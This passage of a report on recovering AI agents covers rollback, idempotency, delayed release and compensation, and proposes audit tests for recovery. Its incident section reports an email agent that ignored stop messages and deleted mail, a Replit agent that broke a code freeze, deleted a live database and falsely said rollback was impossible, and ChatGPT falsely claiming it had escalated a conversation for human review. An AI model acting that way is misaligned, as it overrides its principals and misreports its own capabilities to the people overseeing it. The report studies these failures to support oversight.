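Shah and Kathrotia tested their software on 240 simulated runs. Half contained a planted fault, and in 20 of those a rollback left the server's cache unchanged. Using the full records, they detected 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms, compared with 16.7% of the faults using only a log of tool calls. Without the fields for approvals and caches, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98.3% to 65.0%. Because they planted the faults and designed the records to reveal them, these results show that the format captures the right details, but not how often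 real rollbacks are incomplete.

The check isn't possible when a provider hides its cache. The harness can then record the cache state as unknown and re-send the full prompt without using a stored session. It can also change the first few tokens so that no cached text matches. Both methods require the operator to have a complete, readable transcript, which is a good reason to keep one even when the provider offers to store the conversation.

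## What can be done about actions that cannot be undone?

Even if the manufacturer removes the wrong account number from everything it controls, including the conversation, memory, files and cache, the three payments meant for Harlow Castings have already left its bank. No rollback can recall them, and a rollback that erases the agent's record of having paid may lead it to pay again. Overseers therefore have to stop a restored agent from repeating its actions, and also deal with actions that were wrong the first time. Overseers have good ways to prevent repeats if the outside service cooperates. Delaying actions until someone has had a chance to notice an error is much more reliable than trying to reverse the wrong ones.

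### The output commit problem

Researchers in distributed computing faced this problem decades before language models. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) point out that a printer can't take back a printed character and a cash machine can't recover money it has dispensed. If the system behind the cash machine crashes and returns to an earlier checkpoint, it may have no record of the withdrawal. So before sending any output, the system has to make sure it could recover the state that produced that output. Researchers usually call this the output commit problem.

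One solution is Strom and Yemini's "optimistic recovery" method from 1985, in which the system logs its internal messages in the background. According to the patent on the method, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a message can leave the system only once the log contains every message that led to it. After a crash, the system replays the log and returns to the state in which it sent the message, so it has no reason to send the message again.

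Replay works only if the program is predictable enough. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, replay assumes that the system can identify every event whose outcome isn't fixed in advance, such as the arrival of a message, and log enough detail to repeat it. Between such events, the same starting state always produces the same output.

These methods help a system recover from crashes, not correct mistakes. They ensure that the system never has to return to a point before its output. An overseer who finds a wrong payment wants to return to such a point, but these methods can't get the money back.

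### Why agents make duplicates more likely

Programs normally prevent duplicate actions by attaching a unique reference, called an idempotency key, to each request. If a bank receives the same reference twice, it returns the result of the first request instead of paying again. An ordinary program can store its request and resend it unchanged, but a restored agent writes the request again. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that the new version may not match a key derived from the old one.

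*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference for the payment, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent's framework automatically restores a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent now has no record of having paid, so it requests the transfer again with a new reference. The bank treats this as a new payment, and Bob receives a total of $1,000 in two payments that each look legitimate in the bank's records.

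Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that detects repeated references. A duplicate payment occurred in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one, so the agent doesn't tend to pay twice unless it is restored. Trials with one model and one simulated bank can't show how often duplicates would happen elsewhere.

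Zheng and colleagues blame the unpredictability of language models, whose output can vary because of hardware rounding even when they always choose the most likely token. The cause in this example seems simpler. The agent created the reference after the checkpoint, so the restore erased it. A conventional program that generated a random reference at the same point would also pay twice.

The problem also occurs outside this test. Zheng and colleagues collected public reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in 12 agent frameworks, including emails that CrewAI resent and charges that the automation tool n8n repeated. Developers may have fixed some of these since the survey in March 2026.

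### Approvals that reappear

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also give it back a permission it has already used. In Zheng and colleagues' second example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. The agent receives a single-use token (a digital pass) and uses it. An employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The agent now has the token again and no record of having used it, and the employee tells the agent to delete a different customer's data.

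The simulated service accepted the reused token in both trials when it checked only whether the token was genuine, but it rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used tokens. Having only two trials matters less than usual here because the result depends mostly on how the service checks tokens, not on how the model behaves.

### Why changing the order doesn't help

Recording each action more promptly is not enough, because the agent has to write the record either before or after it acts, and a failure can come in between. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows, of which 30 made payments, 31 sent messages and 35 created or changed resources. They caused a failure between the two steps and then resumed from the latest checkpoint.

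| Order | Situation after the failure | What the restored agent tends to do | Workflows that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, then record | The action happened, but there is no record of it | Repeat the action | 90/96 |
| Record, then act | There is a record, but the action never happened | Skip the action | 93/96 |

Every test included a failure at the worst moment, so these rates don't show how often either error would happen in normal use. They do show that the order of acting and recording determines the kind of error. Acting first is safer when repeating the action is harmless, as with marking a supplier as active. For payments, recording first is probably better, because a supplier is more likely to report a missing payment than a duplicate one.

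### Closing the gap

The harness can close the gap with help from the outside service, in this case a bank. Before acting, the harness writes the intended payment and its reference to an effect log, which rollbacks don't change. It then sends the payment with that reference and logs the result. If a failure occurs before the result is logged, the restored harness finds an entry without a result. It can ask the bank what happened to the payment with that reference, or send exactly the same request again, and the bank will pay at most once.

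This relies on a **stable request identifier**, which has to be the same after a rollback, so the harness should create it, for instance from the invoice number, rather than leave it to the model. The bank also has to recognise repeated identifiers, and some services don't. A stable identifier can also block a correction. If the manager tells the agent to pay Harlow's invoice again, this time into the right account, the bank may treat the request as a repeat of the wrong payment. A deliberate second payment needs a new identifier, and the agent shouldn't be able to create one just because it has no record of the first payment.

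The **effect log** is useful only if every external action goes through it. An agent that can also reach the bank with a shell command could make a payment that isn't in the log. The log must also sit outside the recovery boundary, as it does in Shah and Kathrotia's design.

The **record of used approvals** also has to be out of the rollback's reach, preferably with the service that carries out the action.

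Zheng and colleagues propose an effect log that also handles requests whose wording has changed. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the logged ones. If the new request meant the same thing as a logged one, the software would return the logged result without acting again. If the two differed in something important, such as the recipient, the software would block the new request until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. The software would also warn the agent about approvals that had already been used.

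Zheng and colleagues hadn't built this safeguard, so nobody knows how accurate the comparison would be. Invoices would be hard to compare because Harlow might send two genuine ones for the same amount in one week. A model that mistook the second for a repeat would leave it unpaid and tell the agent that the payment had succeeded.

### Holding actions back

Delayed release can stop a payment that was wrong the first time, which preventing repeats cannot do. The agent works as usual, but the harness holds payments, emails and similar actions in a queue and releases them after a check. Before they are released, an overseer can cancel them completely.

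*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole tasks. It puts file changes in a temporary copy and outside actions in an outbox, and records which earlier results each action draws on. At the end of the task, it checks everything together and either applies the changes and releases the actions or discards them all. Checking everything together can reveal problems that no single step shows, such as when an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it, and prepares to post the summary in a chat channel.

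An agent without Cordon carried out the forbidden action in all 45 risky workflows. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of these actions in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. However, Chen, Dong and colleagues built the workflows around risks that Cordon has rules for, such as leaked secrets and mass deletions. A payment to the wrong Harlow account would still go through unless the check compared the account number with a confirmed one.

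Approving every risky action raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. The approvals in this test took only seconds, but a busy manager would take much longer. On two sets of ordinary tasks, Cordon made no clear difference to success rates.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays only irreversible actions, such as emails and transfers, and notifies the agent that they are queued. It lets the agent make reversible changes immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. The table shows how many unwanted messages each method let through in 500 attempts.

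| Method | Unwanted messages sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the message wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method still delivered all 500 of the messages it was supposed to. Two other methods that hold messages back also let no unwanted ones out, so the benefit comes from the delay, not from anything unique to Atomix. In all these tests, an event such as a tool failure or a timeout triggered the cancellation. The agent that pays Harlow gets no such signal, so a delay helps only if a person or a check finds the error before the payment goes out.

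If $D$ is the time it takes to notice a wrong action and $h$ is the time the harness holds it, the share of wrong actions that delay can stop is

$$P(D \le h)$$

The accounts manager noticed the error at five o'clock. If the harness had held all payments until six, the manager could have cancelled all three. If it had held each payment for an hour, the manager could have cancelled only those the agent requested after four. The manager can still cancel Friday's payment because the bank is already holding it.

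A queue also needs a way for late corrections to reach the actions in it. Atomix numbers groups of actions in sequence and releases a group $T$ only when

$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every resource } r \text{ that } T \text{ reads or changes}$$

Here $e(T)$ is the group's number, and the frontier of $r$ reaches that number once all earlier work on $r$ has finished. This prevents two agents from acting on the same order with outdated information. But it also means a correction to Harlow's record, if submitted as ordinary later work, would wait behind the payment it was meant to stop. The operator would have to cancel the payment directly, or use Atomix's optional final check to compare the payment's account number with a confirmed one.

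Some actions can't wait until the end of a task, such as emailing a supplier a question that the agent needs answered before it can continue. And if a task ends with several irreversible actions, no queue can guarantee that they all happen or none do, unless the outside services have a shared way to confirm them together. The first email may go out before the second fails. Atomix handles this by retrying a limited number of times, then stopping and recording what went out.

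### Compensating actions

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long database transaction into a sequence of short ones. The database either completes them all or runs compensating transactions for those it has completed.

Restate's *Rollback on Failures* shows how to apply this to agents. (Restate makes software that keeps long-running programs going after crashes.) In its example, an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car. Each booking tool adds its own cancellation to a list, and if a later booking fails, the program runs the cancellations in reverse order. With completed actions $a_1, \ldots, a_k$ and compensations $c_1, \ldots, c_k$, the full sequence is

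$$a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_k, c_k, \ldots, c_2, c_1$$

The order matters because a later action may depend on an earlier one. The tool adds the cancellation to the list before it makes the booking, so a failure in between leaves a cancellation for a booking that was never made. Restate advises developers to make cancellations safe to repeat and able to handle a missing booking, so that an unnecessary cancellation does no harm.

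Compensations can also fail. Mohammadi and colleagues injected faults into 30% of the tool calls in a set of customer-service tasks, a far higher rate than normal. Compensation alone produced a correct and clean result in at most 7% of tasks, compared with 57% for Atomix. Restoring a checkpoint and retrying did about as well as Atomix, at 53%, but in the other test it let many unwanted messages go out.

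Finding out what to compensate may be the harder part for an overseer. Restate's example keeps its list of cancellations only while the task runs, so the list would be gone by the time anyone noticed a payment to the wrong account.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. The manager could then look up the memory note that was wrong and find the three completed payments and the scheduled one. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any kind of rollback, and none tests whether an agent can reverse its tools' outside effects after its authority to act has lapsed.

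### Combining snapshots with compensation

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that restores local and outside state together. The system takes a snapshot of the agent's files and running programs and records the current position in a log of requests to outside services. To roll back, it runs a compensating action for each request made after the snapshot, newest first, and restores the local snapshot. It refuses any request for which it has no compensating action.

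The prototype can compensate only for changes to databases. Suppose the agent changes Harlow's account number in a supplier table. Planarian turns this into three steps that the database treats as one:

1. Save the current contents of the rows that are about to change.
2. Make the change.
3. Record which rows it affected.

Planarian can then undo the change by writing the saved contents back, and it can delete any rows that the agent added.

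Taking snapshots and rolling back added 3% to the total time on 50 database tasks. Each request to the database took 1.3 times as long, but requests made up a small part of the total time. On tasks without an outside database, the extra time was 1% for system administration and just under 3% for software configuration. These tests replayed recorded requests to measure speed, so they show that this kind of rollback adds little time, but not how often it restores the right data in ordinary use.

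Agents that could choose to roll back also did better at games, most strikingly in Mario, where the score was 15 times as high. Some of that gain didn't come from rolling back. An agent that took snapshots but couldn't roll back also beat the plain agent, probably because snapshots affect the game's timing. The games also didn't involve outside systems such as banks or email, so the result is evidence about exploration, not about undoing real harm.

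Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can see. If a colleague corrected Harlow's phone number after the agent changed the account number, restoring the old row could erase the correction. Restoring the row also can't reverse what people did with the wrong data before then.

After a rollback, Planarian, like AgentRewind, adds a note about earlier attempts. But it leaves the agent's conversation in place, so the false account number would remain in the context, and an overseer would have to remove it separately.

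Planarian's rule of refusing actions it can't compensate for is sensible, but it would block the invoice agent from making bank transfers. An operator who wants the agent to pay invoices has to accept some actions that the system can't reverse.

### Actions with no adequate compensation

How much a compensating action achieves depends on who received the effect and what they have done since.

| Action | Best available compensation | What may remain |
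|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | Cancel it | A cancellation fee |
| Payment to an honest recipient | Ask for a refund | Fees and delay |
| Payment to a fraudster | Ask the bank to recall it | Most or all of the loss |
| Email with a wrong fact | Send a correction | Whatever the reader did before the correction arrived |
| Email revealing a password | Change the password | Anything someone accessed in the meantime |
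| Email revealing personal information | Ask the reader to delete it | The reader's knowledge |
| Deletion of data with a backup | Restore the backup | Disruption, and changes made since the backup |
| Deletion of the only copy | None | The loss |

Nothing can adequately compensate for disclosures of personal information, payments to people who won't return them, deletions without a copy and many physical actions. An operator can make some of these actions reversible in advance. For example, the operator can require the agent to move files to an archive instead of deleting them, so that they can be restored. The operator can hold the other actions for review or not give the agent the power to take them.

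A tool's name is a poor guide to whether its actions can be undone. A bank transfer may be easy to reverse if it went to a regular supplier and impossible if it went to a thief, and the agent that made it can't tell which. A transfer that the bank could have stopped at noon may be impossible to stop by one o'clock. Operators who classify actions should therefore assume the worst plausible recipient, especially since Atomix sent 300 of 500 unwanted messages when it had the wrong classification.

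## Which deployed systems failed to respond to correction, and what worked?

Deployed systems can have several faults at once, whereas experiments are usually designed to allow only one. The evidence from deployment often consists of screenshots and company statements. In the best-documented cases, sending the model more messages achieved little. People succeeded by killing a process, using the platform's own rollback, clearing the conversation or asking a different model, none of which depended on how the original model responded.

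A correction can fail for at least four reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | What a full record would show | What is likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The system lost the rule | The model's input no longer contained the rule | Keeping rules outside the text that the harness summarises |
| The correction didn't arrive in time | The model acted before its input contained the correction | A stop control that doesn't go through the model |
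| The model received the correction and didn't follow it | The input contained the correction, and the next action went against it | Removing the unwanted text, or the permission to act |
| The overseer had wrong information about recovery | The advice differed from what the recovery tool could do | Documentation and trial restores that don't rely on the agent |

An overseer often can't tell at the time whether a rule has vanished, is waiting in a queue or has had no effect, because in all three cases the screen shows the agent carrying on.

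### Yue's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked the OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that this had been working well on a "toy inbox". In her real inbox, which was much bigger, the agent began deleting emails without asking.

Yue's screenshot shows the messages she sent the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. She killed all the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed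 OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, but some emails were already gone.

Yue says the large inbox triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. This is plausible, and Wang and colleagues later reproduced the same kind of failure in an experiment. But nobody seems to have published the compaction summary from her session, so her explanation is unconfirmed.

Compaction alone also doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, because they were new and an earlier summary can't have dropped them. OpenClaw's code suggests that the harness didn't recognise them as stop commands. The harness checks whether an incoming message is a stop command before treating it as an ordinary message. If it is, the harness ends the run, clears the queue and stops any helper agents. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the harness had previously recognised only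 "/stop" and six single words, such as "stop" and "abort", and only when the word was the whole message. "STOP OPENCLAW" therefore didn't count as a stop command, although "stop" alone would have.

At the time, OpenClaw appears to have held ordinary messages by default until the current run ended, then combined them into one new request. If Yue's agent used that setting, the model received none of her messages while it was deleting her email.

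The code change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. A test release about two days after Yue's posts, OpenClaw (2026), also added "do not do that". All three of her phrases are now on the list, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Still, the link is an inference, because her version and settings aren't public. It is also possible that the model received the messages and carried on. (Laboratory studies have found models acting against a shutdown, but Yue's case doesn't need that explanation.)

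It makes sense for OpenClaw to match whole messages, because "don't stop until the folder is empty" also contains the word "stop". But no list of stop phrases will cover everything an alarmed user might type. OpenClaw's web interface has a stop button, which avoids the problem, but Yue was writing in a messaging app.

OpenClaw has since changed its default and now passes a new message to the model during a run if the run can accept it. The message doesn't interrupt a tool call that has already started, as OpenClaw explains, so a single command that loops through an inbox could finish before the model received the correction. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), the September version lets users on some OpenAI connections correct the model before it finishes its response. The same version resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart, so an overseer who kills the process today should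 check that the task doesn't start again.

### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, he declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, and warned it eleven times in capital letters, but it kept making changes. After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

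The freeze was only an instruction. Replit had no setting to enforce one, and the app used the same database for testing and live data, so the agent had enough access to delete everything.

Lemkin repeated the instruction so often that the model probably received it and didn't follow it. But the work had gone on for nine days, and outsiders can't tell which warnings were still in the model's context when it deleted the data. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as admitting that it "panicked" and ran commands without permission. That doesn't settle the question, because a model can write a plausible confession from the user's complaint alone.

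The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, in a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, but a Replit spokesperson agreed with Lemkin in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), saying that checkpoints had reversed the deletion. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide had described rollback as covering database changes.

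Lemkin had a working recovery tool, but the agent's false statement nearly kept him from using it. That statement is better established as a cause than any other in these incidents, because the user's and the company's accounts match the documentation. According to SaaStr, the agent couldn't read Replit's documentation at the time, and the spokesperson said it had hallucinated the answer.

Within three days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes including separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. By the start of August, the agent could consult the documentation, and a new database screen made it easier to tell the two databases apart, according to Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025). Replit explains that the agent's sessions now connect to the development database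 and that, for most apps, the agent can read live data only through a read-only copy. That restriction would have prevented Lemkin's loss even if the agent had ignored every warning.

The changes helped less with the code freeze. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze. A typed instruction to freeze can also take effect late, because in Replit's current design a queued message waits until the agent finishes its turn, unless the user moves it into the active turn. A separate Stop control interrupts the work, so it is better than typing for an immediate freeze.

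Giving the agent documentation helps only if the documentation is current. The 2025 guide described a rollback that included the database, but Replit's rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default. An agent that relied on the old guide would make the opposite mistake and promise a recovery that doesn't happen. A user can avoid both mistakes by testing a restore on unimportant data before an emergency.

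### Brooks and ChatGPT, May 2025

A chatbot can also mislead its user about how to get it corrected. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, began a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted about three weeks. Fortune (2025) reported that it took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery and that the technology the world depends on was in imminent danger.

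Brooks kept asking ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him more than fifty times, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He eventually stopped believing the discovery was real with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

Gemini's context presumably held only what Brooks told it, not three weeks of ChatGPT's replies. Asking a second chatbot is about as close as a user can get to seeing how a model would respond without the earlier conversation, and this case fits the experiments in which models did better without their own earlier answers. But it isn't a dependable safeguard, because the second chatbot can make its own mistakes, and a user who pastes in a long, one-sided history may reproduce the problem.

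When Brooks stopped believing in the discovery, ChatGPT went on defending it, and he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. According to Futurism, ChatGPT told him that it would escalate the conversation for review and that the conversation had set off an internal moderation flag. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Futurism reports that he found both claims false, because ChatGPT cannot start a human review. Brooks was sceptical enough to ask for proof, but another user might have stopped there, thinking that OpenAI knew about the problem.

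ChatGPT answered Brooks's questions, so his corrections did reach it, but they didn't change its position. Its false promise of a review resembles the Replit agent's false statement about rollback, since each model confidently described a part of its own system that it couldn't inspect. The transcripts make this evidence unusually direct. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

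### Long conversations

Developers have known since at least 2023 that chatbots can go wrong in long sessions. That February, Microsoft added a chat feature to its search engine, Bing. After the first week, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or respond in a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft's explanation was that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person provoking it.

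Microsoft soon limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the user cleared the context by clicking a broom icon. Users objected, and Microsoft quickly raised the limits to 6 and 60, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

A length limit doesn't require anyone to notice that a conversation has gone wrong. It also removes the history instead of trying to counter it, and removing it worked every time in Shnaidman's tests. But the limit also cuts off users who have a good reason for a long conversation. Microsoft said that most users found their answers within five turns, so this drawback may have been acceptable for a search engine, but it wouldn't be for an agent that works for hours.

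OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long interactions, a more serious version of the problem. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI wrote that the safety training "may degrade", though more exactly, the weights stay fixed and a long context can outweigh the training stored in them. Compaction can't be the whole explanation, because these safeguards come largely from training.

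OpenAI then planned to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. In October, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had begun rerouting such conversations to safer models. It also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations picked because they were likely to cause failures. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore probably lower, but the relevant conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the measured rate a lot.

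Rerouting keeps the conversation history but switches the model, so it works only if the new model can recover from the old one's replies. Anthropic tested this ability with real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Opus 4.5 did far worse on Anthropic's similar test with sycophantic conversations. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic didn't select the sycophancy conversations for bad replies, but the gap still suggests that a model's ability to recover can depend on the kind of drift.

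In these cases, starting a new conversation also removes earlier signs that the user is at risk. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT can carry short "safety summaries" from one conversation to another in rare, high-risk situations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company's updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, these figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails.

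The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some were not fully accurate. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious in a later conversation, and opening a new chat wouldn't necessarily remove the summary. OpenAI limits this risk by keeping summaries for a limited time and using them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

Long-running agents can have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that the company paused internal access to one model, trained it to remember instructions better and later restored limited access.

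### What incident reports cannot show

These cases show that corrections can fail in real use, but not how often. Suppose that overseers attempt $N$ corrections, a share $f$ of them fail, and a share $r$ of the failures become public. The number of public reports is then

$$R = N \cdot f \cdot r$$

and outsiders can count only $R$. The same handful of reports could come from a common failure that people rarely publicise or from a rare one that they usually do.

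Whether an incident becomes public also depends on who is affected. Yue works on AI alignment at a large company and Lemkin runs a well-known community, so their posts attracted attention that an accounts manager's might not. Even then, the formal record can be thin. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the entry on Yue's case, is based on one press report, and the database didn't create it until almost four months after the incident.

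Successful corrections are even harder to count, because people have little reason to post about an agent that stopped when they told it to. Yue mentioned her instruction's success on a test inbox only because the same instruction later failed on her real one. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure doesn't measure how often corrections fail.

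Reports also rarely include the exact input to the model at each step, which would show what caused the failure. In Yue's case, a log of the model's input after 6:03 might be enough. If the input contained "STOP OPENCLAW" and the agent went on deleting emails, the model failed to follow the message. If it didn't, the harness failed to deliver the message.

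## What do rules require, and how could recovery be tested?

None of the leading AI rules and developer policies requires an operator to show that a system can return to a known condition. They mostly deal with stopping a system and overriding its output, and the binding duty among them doesn't take effect until December 2027. An auditor could already test recovery by comparing a recovered system with copies that never had the error. The test is fairly simple, but it takes hundreds or thousands of trials to support a claim that failures are rare.

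### Stopping, reversing and restoring

The EU's AI Act is law, while the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary. So is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how each company wants its models to behave.

| Text | Stopping the system | Reversing an output | Restoring earlier state | Binding? |
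|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to halt it in a safe state | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse it | Not mentioned | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST framework | Recommends ways to disengage or deactivate a system | Recommends planning for appeals and overrides | Recommends planning for recovery from incidents, without defining it | No |
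| Singapore's framework | Recommends ways to halt a malfunctioning agent | Recommends human approval before irreversible actions | No test specified | No |
| Model Spec and constitution | Models shouldn't resist shutdown | Models should accept correction | No promise | Only as company policy |

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page doesn't make clear what it means to "reverse the output". If a system recommends refusing a loan, a bank employee can reverse that by approving the loan. If the invoice agent has already paid the wrong account, reversing the payment needs the bank's cooperation, and the wrong account number stays in the agent's memory even if the payment is reversed. The article doesn't define a "safe state" either. For example, an agent that stops halfway through a payment may have no record of having paid. The duties also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate",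 so providers may be able to argue that they aren't required to restore state.

The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The manufacturer's invoice agent probably wouldn't be covered, because paying suppliers isn't a listed use. The amendment mentions agentic AI only as a category for deciding which bodies may assess which systems.

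NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, NIST requested evidence on secure development and deployment through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which imposed no duties. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is meant to produce voluntary guidelines that inform industry-led standards.

The developers' policies concern the model's attitude to correction, so a model could follow them fully and still retrieve a wrong account number from memory. The closest thing to a commitment about restoring state is product documentation, which mostly describes limits. For example, Anthropic warns that rewinding Claude Code can't undo shell commands.

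### A test with four copies

Wang, Wen and colleagues propose studying how errors spread by injecting a known fault, such as a false premise or an omitted message, at a chosen point and keeping clean runs for comparison. An auditor could adapt this design to recovery. For the invoice agent, the test might go as follows:

1. The auditor saves the agent's conversation, memory and files, notes the exact versions of the model and harness, and connects the agent to a simulated bank that records every payment.
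2. The auditor makes four copies. Two receive the Harlow email with a wrong account number, and two receive the same email with the right one.
3. All four copies process the same invoices for long enough that the harness compacts the conversation and saves new memories.
4. A member of staff applies the operator's written recovery procedure to one copy with the wrong number and one with the right number.
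5. All four copies receive new invoices in a new session, including one from Harlow, and the auditor compares the results.

| Copy | Number in the email | Recovery procedure | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Right | Not applied | Provides the clean counterfactual |
| Uncorrected | Wrong | Not applied | Shows whether the error does any harm |
| Recovered | Wrong | Applied | Shows how much of the error remains |
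| Procedure only | Right | Applied | Shows what the procedure damages by itself |

The uncorrected copy lets testers check that the error reached the agent's memory. If it didn't, as in about 16% of MemSecBench cases, any recovery procedure will seem to work.

Someone who would apply the recovery procedure in practice should also apply it in the test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that Article 14 is largely about what overseers can do, including noticing when they trust a system too much. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. An engineer who already knows where the auditor put the wrong number would make the procedure look better than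 it is.

The auditor should also vary the delay between the error and its discovery. A procedure that works after an hour may fail after a month, when the agent has summarised the error several times and the operator has deleted the older checkpoints.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what an overseer would want to know.

| Measure | How to calculate it for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
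| Residual behaviour | The share of Harlow payments that the recovered copy sends to the wrong account, minus the same share for the clean copy |
| Useful state lost | The share of correct, still-needed records in the clean copy that the recovered copy lacks |
| Outside effects left over | Wrong, missing and duplicate payments in the simulated bank after any refunds, by number and value |
| Time to recover | The time from the first report of the error until the agent passes its checks and resumes work, with staff hours listed separately |

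The first measure applies Shnaidman's gap to an agent's actions. The auditor shouldn't combine the four measures into one score, because a procedure can do well on one by doing badly on another. Wiping everything, for example, would probably do well on the first and badly on the second.

The auditor should take the third measure from the bank's records, not the agent's. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe two benchmarks that check agents against a list of the actions that took effect. In UndoBench, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated 56% to 74% of actions that were still in progress or had been delivered twice by the system. Attaching a unique reference to every action cut LIMBO's duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, which is still far too high for payments.

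An agent can handle the test invoices correctly while the wrong number is still in its stored state. An auditor with access to the operator's systems can also search that state for the number and check that the saved versions match. Shah and Kathrotia list three things an auditor has to establish about an agent's state: where its content came from, whether the content survived each rewrite, and whether a recovery was complete. In their design the harness writes the records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Each record includes a hash (a short code computed from the contents) of the previous record, so changing or deleting a record breaks the chain of hashes. With a hosted model, an auditor may have to judge the parts the provider doesn't reveal by behaviour alone.

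### How many trials are enough?

A model can respond differently to the same input, so a single successful recovery could be luck. Suppose a recovered agent has a probability $p$ of paying the wrong account each time. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

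$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials, all without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
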